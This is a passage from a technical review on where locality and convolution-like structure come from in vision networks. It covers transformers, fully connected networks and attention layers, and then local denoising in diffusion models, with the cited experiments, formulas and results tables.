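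Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine and recorded 80,000 images, 64 pixels wide, through the camera of an agent moving around inside. They trained transformers on these images without labels, using the time-based objective that the group later applied to retinal waves, and then fitted a linear readout to tell the two objects apart. When the readout was fitted on 11 views and tested on the twelfth, the transformers matched or beat the chicks. They were also on a par with the chicks when the readout was fitted on a single view and tested on the other 11.

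Untrained transformers did worst, and accuracy rose as the number of training images increased from 1,250 to 80,000. The networks with three, six and nine layers improved at nearly the same rate, so larger transformers did not need more images on this task. The readout used labels, an advantage the chicks did not have. In a control without labels at any stage, a transformer still scored significantly above chance.

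Pandey and colleagues compared the transformer's 80,000 training images with a chick's visual experience by assuming that an animal learns from one image every 100 milliseconds and sleeps half the time, which gives about 430,000 images a day. By this count, the transformer was trained on less than a fifth of the images a chick receives on its first day. But it processed the set 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations, while a chick would have had about 3 million in the week before testing. The conclusion that transformers need no more images than chicks therefore depends on whether repeated images count. The task is also far narrower than ImageNet, because the network had to learn about only one object in one room.

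Pandey and colleagues also trained a 10-layer convolutional network on the same images with the same objective. It beat the transformer by 7.3% and VideoMAE, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of a video, by 19.6%. They suggest that the built-in spatial bias may be responsible, but say more experiments are needed to find the source. The images and objective can't explain the 7.3% difference because they were the same for both networks, but the comparison did not control for depth or size.

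### One pixel per token

A standard vision transformer keeps some locality by cutting the image into patches. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) removed this locality by making each pixel a separate token with a randomly initialised position embedding. Before training, nothing in this network indicates which pixels are neighbours, although it still applies the same weights to every pixel. They compared this network with transformers of the same size that used 2×2 patches.

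| Dataset and model | 2×2 patches | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small model | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet at low resolution, small model | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet at low resolution, large model | 75.6% | 76.9% |

CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images, so a transformer can learn to classify well without built-in locality even from a small dataset. Nguyen and colleagues also found gains in estimating depth and generating images, though the generator worked on the compressed output of another network rather than raw pixels.

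The results do not show that locality is harmful, because the pixel model also does much more computation. Replacing 2×2 patches with single pixels gives four times as many tokens and 16 times as many pairs for attention to compare. With the image size fixed, every reduction in patch size improved accuracy. With the number of tokens fixed, the pixel model was the worst, because 196 single pixels make an image only 14 pixels wide. For an ordinary 224-pixel photograph, the pixel model would have 50,176 tokens and about 65,000 times as many pairs as the standard model, so patches are still necessary in practice.

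Nguyen and colleagues then tried to remove locality from a standard ViT-B by swapping pixels before cutting the image into patches, applying the same swaps to every image.

| Change | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 82.8% |
| No position embeddings | 81.2% |
| 10,000 pairs of pixels swapped | 80.5% |
| 25,000 pairs swapped, almost the whole image | 57.6% |

Scrambling the pixels did far more damage than removing the position embeddings, and it also hurt Kazemian and colleagues' untrained convolutional networks. Yet the pixel transformer, which also starts without locality, worked well. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that scrambling ruins weight sharing as well as locality. In an intact photograph, the fifth pixel of any patch is just to the right of the fourth, so one matrix can detect the same small pattern in all 196 patches. After scrambling, the fourth and fifth pixels come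 from unrelated places that differ from patch to patch, so the shared matrix has no common pattern to detect. With single pixels, the matrix handles only three colour values, which mean the same thing everywhere, and attention can learn which positions belong together.

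## Fully connected and attention networks that acquire convolution-like structure

Like the pixel transformer, a fully connected network has to learn from images which pixels are neighbours. Its weights can still implement a convolution. A 3×3 filter fits into a 4×4 image at four positions, so the equivalent fully connected layer has 16 × 4 = 64 weights. Of these, 36 are four copies of the filter's nine weights and the other 28 are zero. Gradient descent could in principle find this arrangement, but it normally does not when the network is trained on photographs. Several groups have found ways to bring networks closer to it.

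### Local filters from images with sharp edges

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 fully connected units on artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels. To make an image, they draw a smooth random pattern z from a Gaussian distribution and convert each pixel to

x = erf( g·z / √2 ) / Z(g),

where erf is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, g is the gain, and Z(g) keeps the variance at one. A small gain leaves the image almost Gaussian. A large gain pushes most pixels towards one of the two extremes, so light and dark regions meet at sharp edges. At a gain of 3, 58% of pixels are within 0.1 of an extreme before the division by Z(g).

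The correlation between two pixels depends only on their distance, and the images wrap around at the borders, so no position is special. The network has to distinguish images with correlations that extend over about 2.8 pixels from those with correlations that extend over 5.6.

Ingrosso and Goldt measure how concentrated a unit's weights are with the inverse participation ratio,

IPR(w) = Σ wᵢ⁴ / ( Σ wᵢ² )².

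If m weights are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 1/m, which is 0.04 for a patch of 25 pixels and 0.0013 for all 784 pixels. The ratio doesn't depend on where the weights are, so 25 scattered pixels would also give 0.04. Showing that the pixels form a patch requires looking at the weights themselves.

The trained network classified more than 98% of images correctly. About half of its units had a high ratio, with large weights only in one small region, and detected the longer correlations. The other units had weights that oscillated across the whole image and detected the shorter correlations.

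As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt drew Gaussian images with the same covariance as the sharp-edged images of each class. The same network did slightly worse on these, and none of its units became local, with the ratio staying near zero throughout training. Correlations between neighbouring pixels are therefore not enough to produce local filters in this network, even though they are the most obvious sign of local structure in an image.

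With enough units, the local filters covered the whole input. In a one-dimensional version with 100 pixels and 301 units, the filters were shifted copies of nearly the same shape and closely resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task. The fully connected network does not force the copies to be identical, so its weight sharing is only approximate.

### Why the edges matter

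Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, derived an equation for a single ReLU unit early in training on a similar task. For pixels with a variance of one, the weight at pixel i changes at a rate proportional to

φ(aᵢ) − ( (Σ₀ + Σ₁) w )ᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the correlation between pixel i and the unit's weighted sum, measured on the class with longer correlations, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariances of the two classes. The second term mainly limits the size of the weights. The function φ depends on how the values of a single pixel are distributed, and its formula gives the following values.

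| Correlation aᵢ | φ for Gaussian pixels | φ for pixels that are −1 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

For Gaussian pixels, φ is proportional to the correlation, and the weights settle into a few sine waves. For black-and-white pixels, φ boosts strong correlations further. A region whose weights happen to start slightly larger correlates more strongly with the unit's input, grows faster and eventually dominates.

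Ingrosso and Goldt had reached a similar conclusion with a simplified unit. Its learning equation contains the fourth-order cumulant, the part of the joint statistics of four pixels that pairwise correlations do not determine. The cumulant is zero for Gaussian images. When they removed it, the weights stayed spread out at every gain.

Non-Gaussian images do not always produce local filters, however. Lufkin and colleagues predicted that units would fail to become local on elliptical distributions, such as Gaussian images that are each given a random contrast, and simulations confirmed this. Whether local filters emerge therefore depends on how the images depart from a Gaussian distribution.

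Photographs contain the non-Gaussian information needed to learn local features. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) compares two ways of extracting features from 50,000 ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 pixels wide. Principal component analysis, which uses only the covariance, gave periodic patterns that cover the whole image. Independent component analysis, which extracts non-Gaussian features, gave some local ones.

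The artificial task was much easier to learn from than photographs, partly because Ingrosso and Goldt could generate as many images as they wanted. Their experiments on how filters cover the input used 100,000 images per pixel, or 40 million images of 20 by 20 pixels, compared with 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that fully connected networks do not develop convolutional structure by themselves when trained to classify real images.

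### Local connections from a sparsity penalty

Changing the learning rule can help with photographs. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) first compared convolutional networks with locally connected networks, which do not share weights, and with fully connected networks, to measure what the fully connected ones lack. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 passes through the training images.

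| Design | Convolutional | Locally connected | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, two fully connected | 87.05% | 85.86% | 78.63% |
| Eight convolutional layers, two fully connected | 89.79% | 86.07% | 63.62% |

Local connections account for 7 points of the difference in the shallow design and 22 in the deep one. Weight sharing adds only 1 and 4 points, respectively.

*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) suggests one theoretical reason why weight sharing might help less than expected. It analyses networks that learn to reproduce the output of a small convolutional network. When the inputs at different positions are independent, sharing weights across P positions makes learning exactly P times faster. When they are correlated, as in photographs, the positions provide partly redundant information and the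 advantage can shrink. With learning rates tuned to the length of training, the locally connected network performs better in short runs and the convolutional one in long runs.

Since locality mattered most, Neyshabur looked for a training method that would learn it. His method, β-LASSO, adds two operations to each step of gradient descent. It moves every weight towards zero by an amount proportional to a constant λ, then sets any weight with magnitude below βλ to zero. With λ = 0.00001 and β = 50, two of the settings he tried, the threshold is 0.0005. A weight at zero can become nonzero again only if a single update exceeds the threshold, so most connections are removed permanently.

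The penalty and threshold together raised the shallow fully connected network's accuracy from 78.63% to 85.19%, less than a point below the locally connected version. The penalty alone gave 82.45%. The remaining non-zero weights in the first layer formed local patches, although they covered the pixels in each patch sparsely. The layer had fewer non-zero weights than the locally connected layer and only slightly more than the convolutional one.

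The penalty favours having few connections but treats all pixels alike, so it gives no preference to neighbouring pixels. The photographs determine which connections survive. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way would leave the network's accuracy unchanged, with its connections rearranged to match. The augmentation does use the pixel grid, however, so its distortions may supply some of the information about locality.

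### Removing the constraints during training

In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network needs convolution throughout training. They trained a network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the training data and saved copies along the way. They converted each copy into a fully connected network that computes the same outputs, with zeros outside the filter windows and repeated weights inside them. They then trained the converted networks for another 100 passes, with every weight free to change.

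| Network | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary random weights | 55% to 57.5% |
| Converted before any training | 62.5% |
| Converted after about 20 passes | Above 72% |
| Converted after 150 passes | About 72% |
| Convolutional throughout | About 72% |

Starting from an untrained convolutional network already improved accuracy by at least five points, and about 20 passes through the training data under the convolutional constraints were enough to match or beat the network that kept them throughout. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that convolution helps mainly early in training, by steering the network away from solutions that fit the training images but generalise poorly.

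However, the converted networks moved only slightly away from convolution. D'Ascoli and colleagues measured this by dividing the Euclidean norm of the weights outside the filter windows by the norm of all the weights. This ratio never exceeded 8%, compared with about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. The second stage used a tenth of the original learning rate, which probably also kept the weights close to their starting point.

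The few changes that occurred were useful. In copies converted at intermediate times, the weights outside the windows formed faint silhouettes of objects, which acted as templates for whole images. These weights classified images poorly by themselves but improved the network when combined with the local filters.

### How attention can compute a convolution

Attention layers have no fixed windows, but they can reproduce a convolution exactly if they are given the relative positions of pixels. *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* (Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi, 2019) proves this by construction. A 3×3 filter combines nine pixels, so the layer uses nine heads, each of which copies the pixel at one offset from the current position.

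1. Set the query and key matrices for image content to zero, so that attention depends only on position.
2. Describe the offset δ = (δ₁, δ₂) between two pixels with the three numbers ‖δ‖², δ₁ and δ₂.
3. Give the head with target offset Δ the weights −α(1, −2Δ₁, −2Δ₂) for these numbers. Its attention score is then −α‖δ − Δ‖² plus a constant, which the softmax cancels.
4. Make α large, so that nearly all the attention goes to the pixel at offset Δ.
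5. Use the head's value matrix to multiply that pixel by the filter's weights for this offset, and add up the nine heads.

The constant α determines how sharply a head focuses. On a large grid, the target pixel receives the following share of the attention.

| α | Share for the target pixel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 99.98% |

The construction uses K² attention heads to express a K×K convolution. It can produce the full number of output channels only if each head is wide enough, but transformers usually divide their channels among the heads. The proof also requires relative position encodings, whereas a standard vision transformer uses absolute ones.

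The theorem shows what attention can compute but not what it learns in training, so Cordonnier and colleagues trained networks with six attention layers of nine heads each on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.8% |
| Attention by position, using the three numbers above | 93.8% |
| Attention by position, learned encoding | 91.8% |
| Attention by position and content, learned encoding | 87.1% |

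In the second network, the heads moved during training until their centres formed a grid around the current pixel. This result is partly built in, because each head attends to a single round spot that starts near the current pixel. The network with a learned encoding is better evidence because its position vectors start out random. Some heads in its first layers still learned to attend to single nearby pixels, while others attended to distant or symmetrical groups of pixels. Accuracy fell as the attention became more flexible, but Cordonnier and colleagues warn that the largest network was also harder to train.

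### Convolution in the starting weights

Because attention can imitate convolution, a designer can start a transformer as a convolutional network and let training change it. d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, did this in the first 10 of a transformer's 12 layers. Each head computes its attention as

(1 − σ(λ)) · content attention + σ(λ) · position attention,

where σ(λ) is a trainable gate between 0 and 1. The position part starts as the construction above, with each head centred on a different offset. The gate starts at 0.73, so position has more influence than content at first.

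The starting bias helped most when images were scarce. Trained on 5% of ImageNet with the same recipe, the small ConViT reached 47.8% accuracy and DeiT reached 34.8%. With all of ImageNet, they reached 81.4% and 79.9%. The ConViT also had 27 million parameters to DeiT's 22 million, so d'Ascoli and colleagues compared versions of a larger model with the same number of heads and channels.

| Version | All of ImageNet | 10% of ImageNet |
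|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| Position attention added, gate fixed, random start | 81.6% | 54.6% |
| Trainable gate, random start | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| Trainable gate, convolutional start | 82.2% | 59.7% |

Convolutional initialization contributes only 2.8 of the 11.9 points gained with a tenth of the data. More than half of the gain comes from adding attention based on relative position, which is a change to the architecture. The results are therefore stronger evidence for building in position information than for changing the starting weights alone.

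Training removed much of the initial bias. In layers 6 to 10 of the small ConViT, the average gate fell to zero, so attention there did not depend on relative position. Some heads in the first five layers still used relative position. DeiT's attention, by contrast, became more local in every layer during the first few passes through the training data, then widened again in the upper layers.

When d'Ascoli and colleagues froze the 10 modified attention layers at their convolutional initialization and trained the rest, the larger model reached 78.6% on all of ImageNet, half a point below ordinary attention. When the frozen layers lacked the convolutional initialization, it reached 73.7%. This resembles Cazenavette's finding that convolutional networks can do well with frozen random filters.

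Later methods put the bias into the starting weights without changing the architecture. In *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, Trockman and Kolter (2023) copied two patterns they had seen in trained transformers. They set the product of the query and key matrices close to the identity matrix, and the product of the value and output matrices close to the negative identity matrix.

The first setting makes patches attend to each other if their vectors are similar. Sinusoidal position embeddings are similar for nearby patches, so attention starts out local. The second setting makes the layer output the negative of an average of the surrounding patches. The skip connection then adds the patch itself, so the result is roughly a filter that emphasises how a patch differs from its neighbours. Trockman and Kolter report gains of more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet.

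Zheng, Li and Lucey (2024), in *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers*, stay closer to the construction by Cordonnier's group. They make each head start by copying the patch at one random offset within a small window. They find suitable query and key matrices by running an optimiser on the position embeddings for about five seconds, without any images. Their method did better than mimetic initialisation on small datasets. Replacing learned position embeddings with sine waves, with no other change, raised a small transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.2% to 83.2%.

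Zheng and colleagues also explain why a single frozen random filter per map can be enough in ConvMixer. Many of a network's maps carry nearly the same information, so applying different filters to similar maps is like applying several filters to one map. If the D maps are mixtures of only k independent ones and D is at least k·f², the mixing weights can build any f×f filter. With 192 maps and 3×3 filters, this holds for k up to 21.

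*Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (Trockman and Kolter, 2026) extends mimetic initialization to the small two-layer networks inside each block by giving the first layer's weights a slightly positive or negative average. On CIFAR-10, this method's advantage mostly disappeared with longer training, while the advantage of starting with local attention or convolution remained. On ImageNet with DeiT's training recipe, the method raised accuracy after 100 passes through the data from 68.4% to 68.8%. Adding the attention method brought only small further gains, so the 4% gain reported in 2023 probably depends on the simpler training recipe.

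Starting weights can improve a vision transformer without imitating convolution. *Procedural Core* (2026) describes training a one-million-parameter transformer on abstract generated patterns, then expanding it into the starting weights of an 85-million-parameter vision transformer. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.2 points. Much of the benefit seems to come from preventing a few patches from acquiring unusually large vectors, which has no obvious connection with locality.

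### Where the bias is and how to find it

Local filters in a trained network can therefore come from its connections, its starting weights, its learning rule or its training images. To distinguish these sources, one can rearrange the pixels of every training image in the same way and train again. The last column gives the expected result.

| Source of locality | Local before training? | Effect of rearranging the pixels |
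|---|---|---|
| Connections (a convolutional network) | Yes, and always | Windows stay compact, accuracy falls |
| Starting weights (ConViT) | Yes, but training can change it | Network starts with the wrong neighbours |
| Learning rule (β-LASSO) | No | Same accuracy, connections follow the pixels |
| Images (the sharp-edged patterns) | No | Same accuracy, connections follow the pixels |

Training can change structure set by the starting weights but not structure set by the connections. A convolutional network still has no weights outside its windows after training, whereas the converted networks had small ones and ConViT's gates had closed in some layers. The Gaussian control is more informative for separating the effect of the learning rule from that of the images, because it changes only the images. Neyshabur did not run this control, so it is unclear whether his penalty would find local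 connections from pairwise correlations alone.

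## Local denoising in diffusion models: architecture or image statistics

Fully connected networks can learn local filters from suitable images, so locality in a trained network need not come from its connections. Researchers now disagree about where locality comes from in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. During training, the network learns to predict a clean image from a copy with random noise added. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts a clean image, and the program moves the noisy picture part of the way towards that prediction and lowers the noise level.

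The denoising network in a diffusion model is often a U-Net, a convolutional encoder-decoder with skip connections. The deep image prior uses a similar network but fits it to one image instead of thousands. At low noise levels, the denoising network's prediction for a pixel depends mostly on nearby pixels.

### The ideal denoiser copies its training images

Training minimises the squared error between the predicted and the clean image. The best possible prediction is therefore the average of all the training images that could have produced the noisy picture, weighted by how probable each one is. If the noisy picture is y = x + σ · noise, where x is one of N training images, the ideal denoiser is

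D(y) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

A training set of two images, a row of eight white pixels (all 1) and a row of eight black ones (all −1), shows what this formula does. Take the noisy row

0.9, 1.2, 0.4, 0.7, −0.8, −0.5, −1.1, −0.3.

Its squared distance is 12.09 from the white row and 14.09 from the black one. The weights depend on the noise level.

| Noise σ | Weight of the white row | Weight of the black row | Prediction for every pixel |
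|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 44% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

The right half of the noisy row is dark, but the prediction is the same for every pixel because the formula weights whole images. As the noise level falls, even a small difference in distance gives the closer image nearly all the weight. In a real run, the noisy row also moves towards the prediction at each step, which shifts still more weight to that image. The process always ends at either the white row or the black row.

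With any finite training set, a diffusion model that perfectly minimized its training loss would only reproduce its training images, so a model that generates new images must fall short of that minimum in some systematic way.

### Patches from anywhere in the training images

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute the shortfall to the two constraints of a convolutional network. Each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input, and the network treats all positions alike. They derived the denoiser with the lowest squared error under these constraints. For pixel i it is

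D(y)ᵢ = Σ w(p) · (central pixel of p), with w(p) proportional to exp(−‖yᵢ − p‖² / 2σ²),

where yᵢ is the noisy patch around pixel i. The sum runs over every patch p of the same size, from every position in every training image. Each constraint has a separate effect.

| Constraint | The formula compares | It can generate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whole images | Training images |
| Equal treatment of positions | Whole images, shifted to every position | Shifted training images |
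| Locality | Patches at the same position | Mosaics of patches that keep their places |
| Both | Patches from any position | Mosaics of patches in any place |

The formula with both constraints keeps the light and dark halves of the noisy row above separate when σ = 1, patches are three pixels wide, and the row wraps around.

| | Values along the row |
|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 |
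| Denoiser with patches of three | 0.9 1.0 1.0 0.3 −0.5 −1.0 −1.0 −0.5 |

Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel of the finished picture equals the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. If the training set is one all-black and one all-white image, each pixel must therefore have the majority colour of its patch. In the row of eight pixels, no pixel may then differ from both of its neighbours. Of the 256 possible black-and-white rows, 46 meet this condition, so the two training images allow 44 new pictures. The number of new pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

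Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on small convolutional networks without attention. They gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. The table shows the median r², where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Training images | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
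| CelebA faces | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The formula reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in denoising, the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so distant parts of the picture can independently turn into legs.

Attention violates the assumption of locality, and the local theory's predictions agreed less closely with a U-Net that had attention layers and was trained on CIFAR-10. The median r² between the predictions and the network's images was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. Many of the network's images resembled the patch mosaic with a coherent object carved out of it. Kamb and Ganguli do not have a theory of how attention does this.

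The result for faces needed a different formula. The U-Net's pictures of faces matched the version with locality alone, in which patches keep their places. The ResNet's matched the version with both constraints, adjusted for the zeros at the border, which reveal position near the edge. The ResNet's receptive field is at most 17 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image. Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every CelebA photograph, and the U-Net apparently learned to use position because its receptive field covers the whole image.

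The theory also does not determine the width of the patches. Kamb and Ganguli measured it in the trained networks at each noise level and found that it shrank from most of the image to a few pixels as the noise decreased. A network's connections are the same at every noise level, so they cannot explain the shrinking by themselves.

### The best linear denoiser is already local

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, derive the neighbourhoods from the training images instead. They start from the best denoiser that only forms weighted sums of pixels, known as the Wiener filter. For images with their average subtracted, it multiplies the noisy picture by

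W = U · diag( λᵢ² / (λᵢ² + σ²) ) · Uᵀ,

where the columns of U are the principal components of the training images and λᵢ² is the variance along component i. The filter splits the noisy picture into these components, shrinks each one and adds them up again. With σ = 1, it keeps 90% of a component with a variance of 9 and 9% of one with a variance of 0.1.

Each row of W lists how much every input pixel contributes to one output pixel. The contributions below are for a long line of pixels with a variance of 1, where the correlation between two pixels d places apart is 0.9ᵈ.

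| Noise σ | Same pixel | 1 away | 2 away | 4 away | 8 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.052 | 0.043 | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.218 | 0.137 | 0.086 | 0.034 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.916 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

This filter is local although its calculation includes no window or convolution. Nearby pixels contribute because they correlate with the pixel being denoised. If all pixels were uncorrelated, each estimate would depend only on its own pixel. The neighbourhood also shrinks as the noise falls, because a nearly clean pixel's own value is already a good estimate. The patch theory needed measurements of trained networks to obtain this pattern.

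To see whether real networks behave this way, Lukoianov and colleagues calculated how much the predicted value of one pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net without attention and a diffusion transformer, in which every patch can attend to every other, gave similar sensitivity maps at each noise level, and both resembled the Wiener filter.

The comparison is visual, with no numerical scores, and the maps depend on how they are measured. Networks trained to predict the noise instead of the clean image gave much narrower maps at high noise levels, which Lukoianov and colleagues attribute to numerical error. They also scaled each map separately, which makes the maps look more local than a common scale would.

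### Changing the images

Stronger evidence comes from changing the images while keeping the network the same. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred faces, the U-Net's maps varied with position in the image. The prediction for a pixel near one eye also depended on the other eye, as expected from the correlations in the face images.

Lukoianov and colleagues then added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, in the same place but in a random colour, and trained a new U-Net. The network's maps took on the shape of the letter wherever the letter's variance was more than about a tenth of the noise variance.

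The Wiener filter explains why a faint pattern has such an effect. If the letter covers m pixels and each colour value changes by at most γ, the filter keeps a share of the pattern equal to

γ²m / (γ²m + 3σ²).

For an invented letter of 150 pixels with γ = 0.1, this is 33% at σ = 1, even though the noise in each pixel is 17 times as large as the typical change from the letter. The letter's pixels all change together, so combining them recovers a signal that is hidden by noise in any single pixel.

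The experiment shows that convolution does not force a U-Net to use compact neighbourhoods. It does not rule out a weaker influence, since a U-Net's receptive field usually covers the whole image and so allows neighbourhoods that are not compact.

### Which formula predicts the trained network

Lukoianov and colleagues also built their own patch formula, which replaces the square patches with a separate mask for each pixel. Each mask keeps the input pixels whose Wiener weight is at least 2% of the largest weight. They compared the formula's images with those a trained U-Net generated from the same noise. The table shows the average r² over 128 images. A negative value means the formula did worse than a constant prediction.

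| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.549 | 0.400 | 0.187 |
| Wiener filter | 0.408 | 0.818 | 0.469 |
| Square patches (Kamb and Ganguli) | 0.303 | 0.831 | 0.402 |
| Masks from the correlations | 0.589 | 0.902 | 0.491 |
| Second U-Net, different starting weights | 0.852 | 0.981 | 0.969 |

The masks derived from the correlations beat the square patches on all five datasets in the study, and the plain Wiener filter beat the square patches on four. Lukoianov and colleagues did not require the new formula to treat all positions alike, because doing so did not improve it.

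The scores call for some caution. The square patches reached 0.90 on CIFAR-10 in the original tests and 0.303 here, but the two studies used different networks, and one reports medians and the other averages, so the difference is weak evidence about the formula. The Wiener filter scored 0.408 on CIFAR-10 over 128 pictures but 0.674 over 16 in an appendix. The new formula's score also depends on the threshold for its masks. On MNIST, Lukoianov and colleagues raised the score from 0.418 to 0.492 by lowering the threshold from 2% to 0.5%.

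On the three photographic datasets, the formula's pictures were closer to the training images than the second U-Net's were. On CIFAR-10, the average distance to the nearest training image was 0.040 for the formula and 0.079 for the U-Net. The order was reversed on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. On MNIST, the distances were 0.204 for the formula and 0.103 for the U-Net. The formula predicts the network's pictures better than its rivals do, but it underestimates how far they are from the training images for photographs and overestimates it for digits and clothing.

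The argument from data has a larger gap, because correlations between pixels produce a local denoiser only if something prevents the network from learning the ideal one. The ideal denoiser depends only on the training images, and it is not local, since it compares whole images at every noise level. The Wiener filter cannot match it because it is restricted to weighted sums. For real networks, Lukoianov and colleagues point out that at low noise the training examples cover only small regions around the training images, so the training objective does not determine the prediction elsewhere. They propose that outside those regions, networks preserve the strong components of the input. That preference is also an inductive bias, though a different one from convolution.

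### Replies from 2026

Levine and Weiss (2026) argue in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that neither architecture nor image statistics alone is enough to explain local denoising. They trained five versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and generated pictures with each from the same starting noise.

| U-Net | Generated faces |
|---|---|
| Three pooling layers (standard) | New and fairly realistic |
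| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted |
| Three pooling layers, fewer channels | Blurred |
| Three pooling layers, borders that wrap around | No regard for location |

All five versions had the same data, so the data cannot explain why one copied and another did not. The last two have the same receptive field as the standard version, so neighbourhood size cannot fully explain the difference either. Levine and Weiss show example pictures but give no scores. With many more faces, the version with four pooling layers might also copy less.

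They found that a network can generate new pictures without locality. A fully connected network with 1,000 hidden units copied the 1,000 faces, but versions with 500 and 100 units produced new ones, with progressively less detail. They also proved that a diffusion model with a linear denoiser generates samples from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the training images. Such a model therefore gives identical results for any two datasets that share these statistics, even if their images look different. The Wiener filter, which uses only the mean and covariance, can explain the shape of a neighbourhood, but generating a sharp, realistic face requires more information about the images.

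*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) treats the patch formulas as members of one family. Niedoba and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing masks with graded weights, which they fitted to a trained network on CIFAR-10. This reduced the errors of all three formulas they tested, most of all for one based on square patches. They suggest that masks derived from correlations or from a network's own gradients were already closer to the best ones. Because the weights were fitted to a trained network, they describe its neighbourhoods but do not show how those neighbourhoods arose.

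Niedoba and colleagues also cite earlier findings that networks with different architectures often produce nearly the same picture from the same noise, and that this can happen even when they are trained on separate parts of a dataset. This fits the explanation based on image statistics, because the separate parts share correlations but not images.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) continues the architectural side of this work, extending the patch theory to models in which each position holds one of K symbols and the noise swaps symbols at random. A w×w patch has K^(w²) possible contents. In black-and-white images, a 3×3 patch has 512, compared with 2⁷⁸⁴ for a whole 28×28 image, so the same patches recur often enough to recombine. The paper builds the constraints into its models, so it shows the effects of locality but not why an unconstrained network becomes local.

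### Where architecture and data favour different neighbourhoods

On ordinary photographs, the architecture of a convolutional network and the correlations between pixels both favour denoising over compact neighbourhoods, so a good match with either theory cannot show which one explains the locality. Distinguishing them requires cases where their predictions differ.

| Images and network | Architecture allows or favours | Correlations favour | Trained network uses |
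|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, transformer | Any patch | Nearby pixels | Nearby pixels |
| CIFAR-10 with a faint W, U-Net | Compact neighbourhoods | The letter | The letter |
| Faces, U-Net | The same neighbourhood everywhere | Different ones at each place | Different ones at each place |
| Faces, ResNet | At most 17 of 32 pixels across | Different ones at each place | Patches from any position, except near the border |

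In the first three cases the network's neighbourhood followed the correlations in the images. In the fourth it could not, because the receptive field was too narrow to provide information about the position of a pixel in the centre of the image. The evidence so far suggests that the network's connections limit how far the neighbourhood can extend, and that correlations in the images largely determine the neighbourhood within that limit. Training the narrow ResNet on images with the letter W would test this directly. If the explanation is right, the network's maps should contain only the part of the letter that fits inside the receptive field.

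With transformers, experimenters can run the opposite test and narrow the neighbourhood. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how to do this without retraining, by limiting each patch's attention in a trained transformer to a small radius. The result is only roughly local, because information can still travel further over several layers.

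Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way would separate the two accounts more sharply. The same test can show where a classifier's local filters come from. The Wiener filter would predict the same pictures in scrambled form. If the images alone determined the neighbourhoods, a U-Net should learn scattered neighbourhoods and generate equally good pictures once the pixels are put back in order. If convolution matters, the U-Net should do worse than on the original images, while a transformer with one pixel per token should be unaffected.

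Another test would transform the images so that all pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Photographs would still contain edges, but the Wiener filter would use only the pixel it is predicting. If a U-Net and a transformer both still relied on neighbouring pixels, this reliance would come from structure in the images beyond pairwise correlations, which Lukoianov and colleagues acknowledge their formula leaves out. If only the U-Net did, it would come from the U-Net's architecture.

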